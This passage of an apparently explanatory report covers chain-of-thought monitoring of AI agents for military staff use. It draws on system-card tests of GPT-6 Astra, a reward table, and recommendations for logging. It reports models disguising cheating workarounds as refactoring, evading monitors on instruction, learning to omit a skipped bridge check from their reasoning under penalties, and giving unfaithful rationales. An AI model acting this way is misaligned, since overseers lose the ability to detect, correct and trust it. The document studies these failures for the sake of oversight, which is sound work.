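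The paper argues that monitoring can work because a model has to write down its reasoning when an action is too complicated to work out otherwise. If the text is readable, a monitor can then catch a harmful action. But the argument does not cover harmful actions simple enough to need no written reasoning, and there are more of these as models improve.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring a model's stated reasoning to work. The model must need the text for complex reasoning, and the text must be readable and reflect the model's computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better with the text than with a record of actions alone. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports all the measurements for these conditions, although together they cover every measurement.

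### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra performed a task, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor received only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final output, or everything.

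In some of the tests, Astra had to say whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. In others, it had to say which steps it had taken on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its work had a certain property, such as cheating on a programming task.

OpenAI scored the monitor by g-mean², which is the share of real cases it caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

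Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only the actions. But for most text lengths, monitoring through reasoning worked less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol when monitors saw everything, but easier when they saw only the actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in the reasoning-only tests to shorter texts, some of which were empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

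Length does not explain every result. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a medical question shifted Astra's answers. Even Astra's longer reasoning texts gave what looked like an independent rationale, but its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. This is nearly the opposite of Young's finding about reasoning and answers, so an army has to test the model it intends to use.

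On programming tasks that could not be done honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol described its workaround fairly openly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment. A reviewer could similarly miss an unchecked assumption if a staff agent called it "a planning simplification".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability has decreased but calls preserving it "a core goal of the research program". It also calls for ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on its stated reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.

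OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but it is also harder to monitor, so some of its misbehaviour may have gone unnoticed.

According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. In its own tests, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models.

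### The price of readable reasoning

Writing out its reasoning delays a model's answer. For a hypothetical model that produces 100 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would add 30 seconds, while 300 tokens would add three. A developer would therefore want a model that needs less reasoning text.

Developers could save more by letting models reason in internal numbers that never become words. Davies and Bearman expect this could make models considerably more efficient and capable, and say research models have shown that such reasoning is possible. Press reports claim that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. A developer that keeps its models' reasoning in words may fall behind competitors that do not, so each has reason to hesitate unless the others also keep theirs in words.

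Monitoring also needs computing power, because a second model has to read what the first one writes. OpenAI says monitoring every use of Astra in which the model operates other software has a "significant compute cost".

A developer may also have to give up penalising an agent for what it writes in its reasoning. Suppose a planning agent sometimes skips checking a bridge's weight limit and says so in its reasoning. It earns more reward when it skips the check, because it finishes the plan sooner and the grader does not notice. The developer might be tempted to penalise any text that mentions skipping the check.

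| What the agent does | Reward for the plan | Penalty for the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the bridge | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Skips the check and writes that it did | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Skips the check and does not mention it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Training favours the third option. The reasoning now looks better, but the trucks still arrive at an unchecked bridge and the reviewer no longer gets the warning. The developer should instead correct the grader to reward checking the bridge.

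Leaving a model's reasoning out of the grading may not be enough to keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning can also become harder to monitor when rewards fail to capture what the developer wants. According to earlier work the paper cites, reasoning can leak into the grading by accident, and training a model to write acceptable answers can change its reasoning because the same network writes both.

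OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further than a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. An army that depends on readable reasoning should not rely on this promise alone. It can write a minimum score on its own monitoring tests into the contract and repeat the tests before accepting each new model.

### What a record of reasoning should contain

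Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They argue that testers should judge an agent by its whole sequence of steps, because an acceptable final plan can hide an unsafe action or an invented result along the way. They ask for much more than the reasoning text:

- A log with the time of each step, including which tools, notes and messages the agent used.
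- The source of every input and when the agent obtained it.
- A recording of everything that outside systems returned, so that testers can replay the run without those systems.
- A note of who gave each agent its task and authority, and what resulted.

The source of each input matters most when an agent keeps notes. Suppose the agent receives no radar reports overnight and notes that the enemy radar has probably left. The next shift sees "no radar on the road" in its picture of the area and sends the drone. Unless the record separates observations from inferences, the new shift cannot tell that nobody has checked the road. The same error can occur when one agent summarises another's message and drops the word "probably".

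Testers may want a language model to review these records, since a long mission can produce more text than people can read. Richard and colleagues report that in a comparison of such automated judges, none did well on every kind of task. In another study, changing an agent's reasoning text but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by as much as 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using automated judges to explore records and decide what people should examine, but not to certify a system.

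Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agents work and did not test any military system. Many of the methods they suggest come from recent papers, and nobody has validated those methods in a headquarters. They leave open how to show that officers can supervise an agent effectively, which they consider the largest gap.

### What a reader can safely conclude

A complete record shows which steps the agent took in the scenarios tested, and a tester can check those steps against written rules. If the rules require a bridge check before the agent proposes a route, the record shows whether the agent made one. Even if the agent's stated reasoning is sensible, the tester cannot conclude that it will make the check in a new scenario. Hint tests with realistic cues, such as a commander's known preference or an outdated report, would show which influences the agent's stated reasoning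 tends to leave out. These results can go into the assurance case.

A staff officer can use the text as a list of claims to check. If one claim is that the patrol needs five hours, and the officer knows it needs two, the officer has a good reason to reject the recommendation or ask again. Finding no mistake is a much weaker reason to accept it, because the text may omit the real cause of the recommendation. The officer should be especially careful when the recommendation matches what a superior already wanted, and can rerun the request without that preference. Richard and colleagues also want headquarters to record when and why officers reject recommendations, since a near-perfect approval rate may mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is checking.

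An investigator can establish what the agent received, what it wrote and what the officer could have read. An incriminating sentence deserves attention, but the investigator still has to check it against the agent's actions. To find out whether the operations officer's note led the agent to choose the drone, the investigator has to replay the case with and without the note. Suppose the agent recommends the drone in 45 of 50 runs with the note and 20 of 50 without it. The note clearly made the recommendation more likely. If the note never pushes the agent towards the patrol, about 25 of the 45 drone recommendations would not have occurred without it. The investigator still cannot tell whether the recommendation that preceded the ambush was one that depended on the note.
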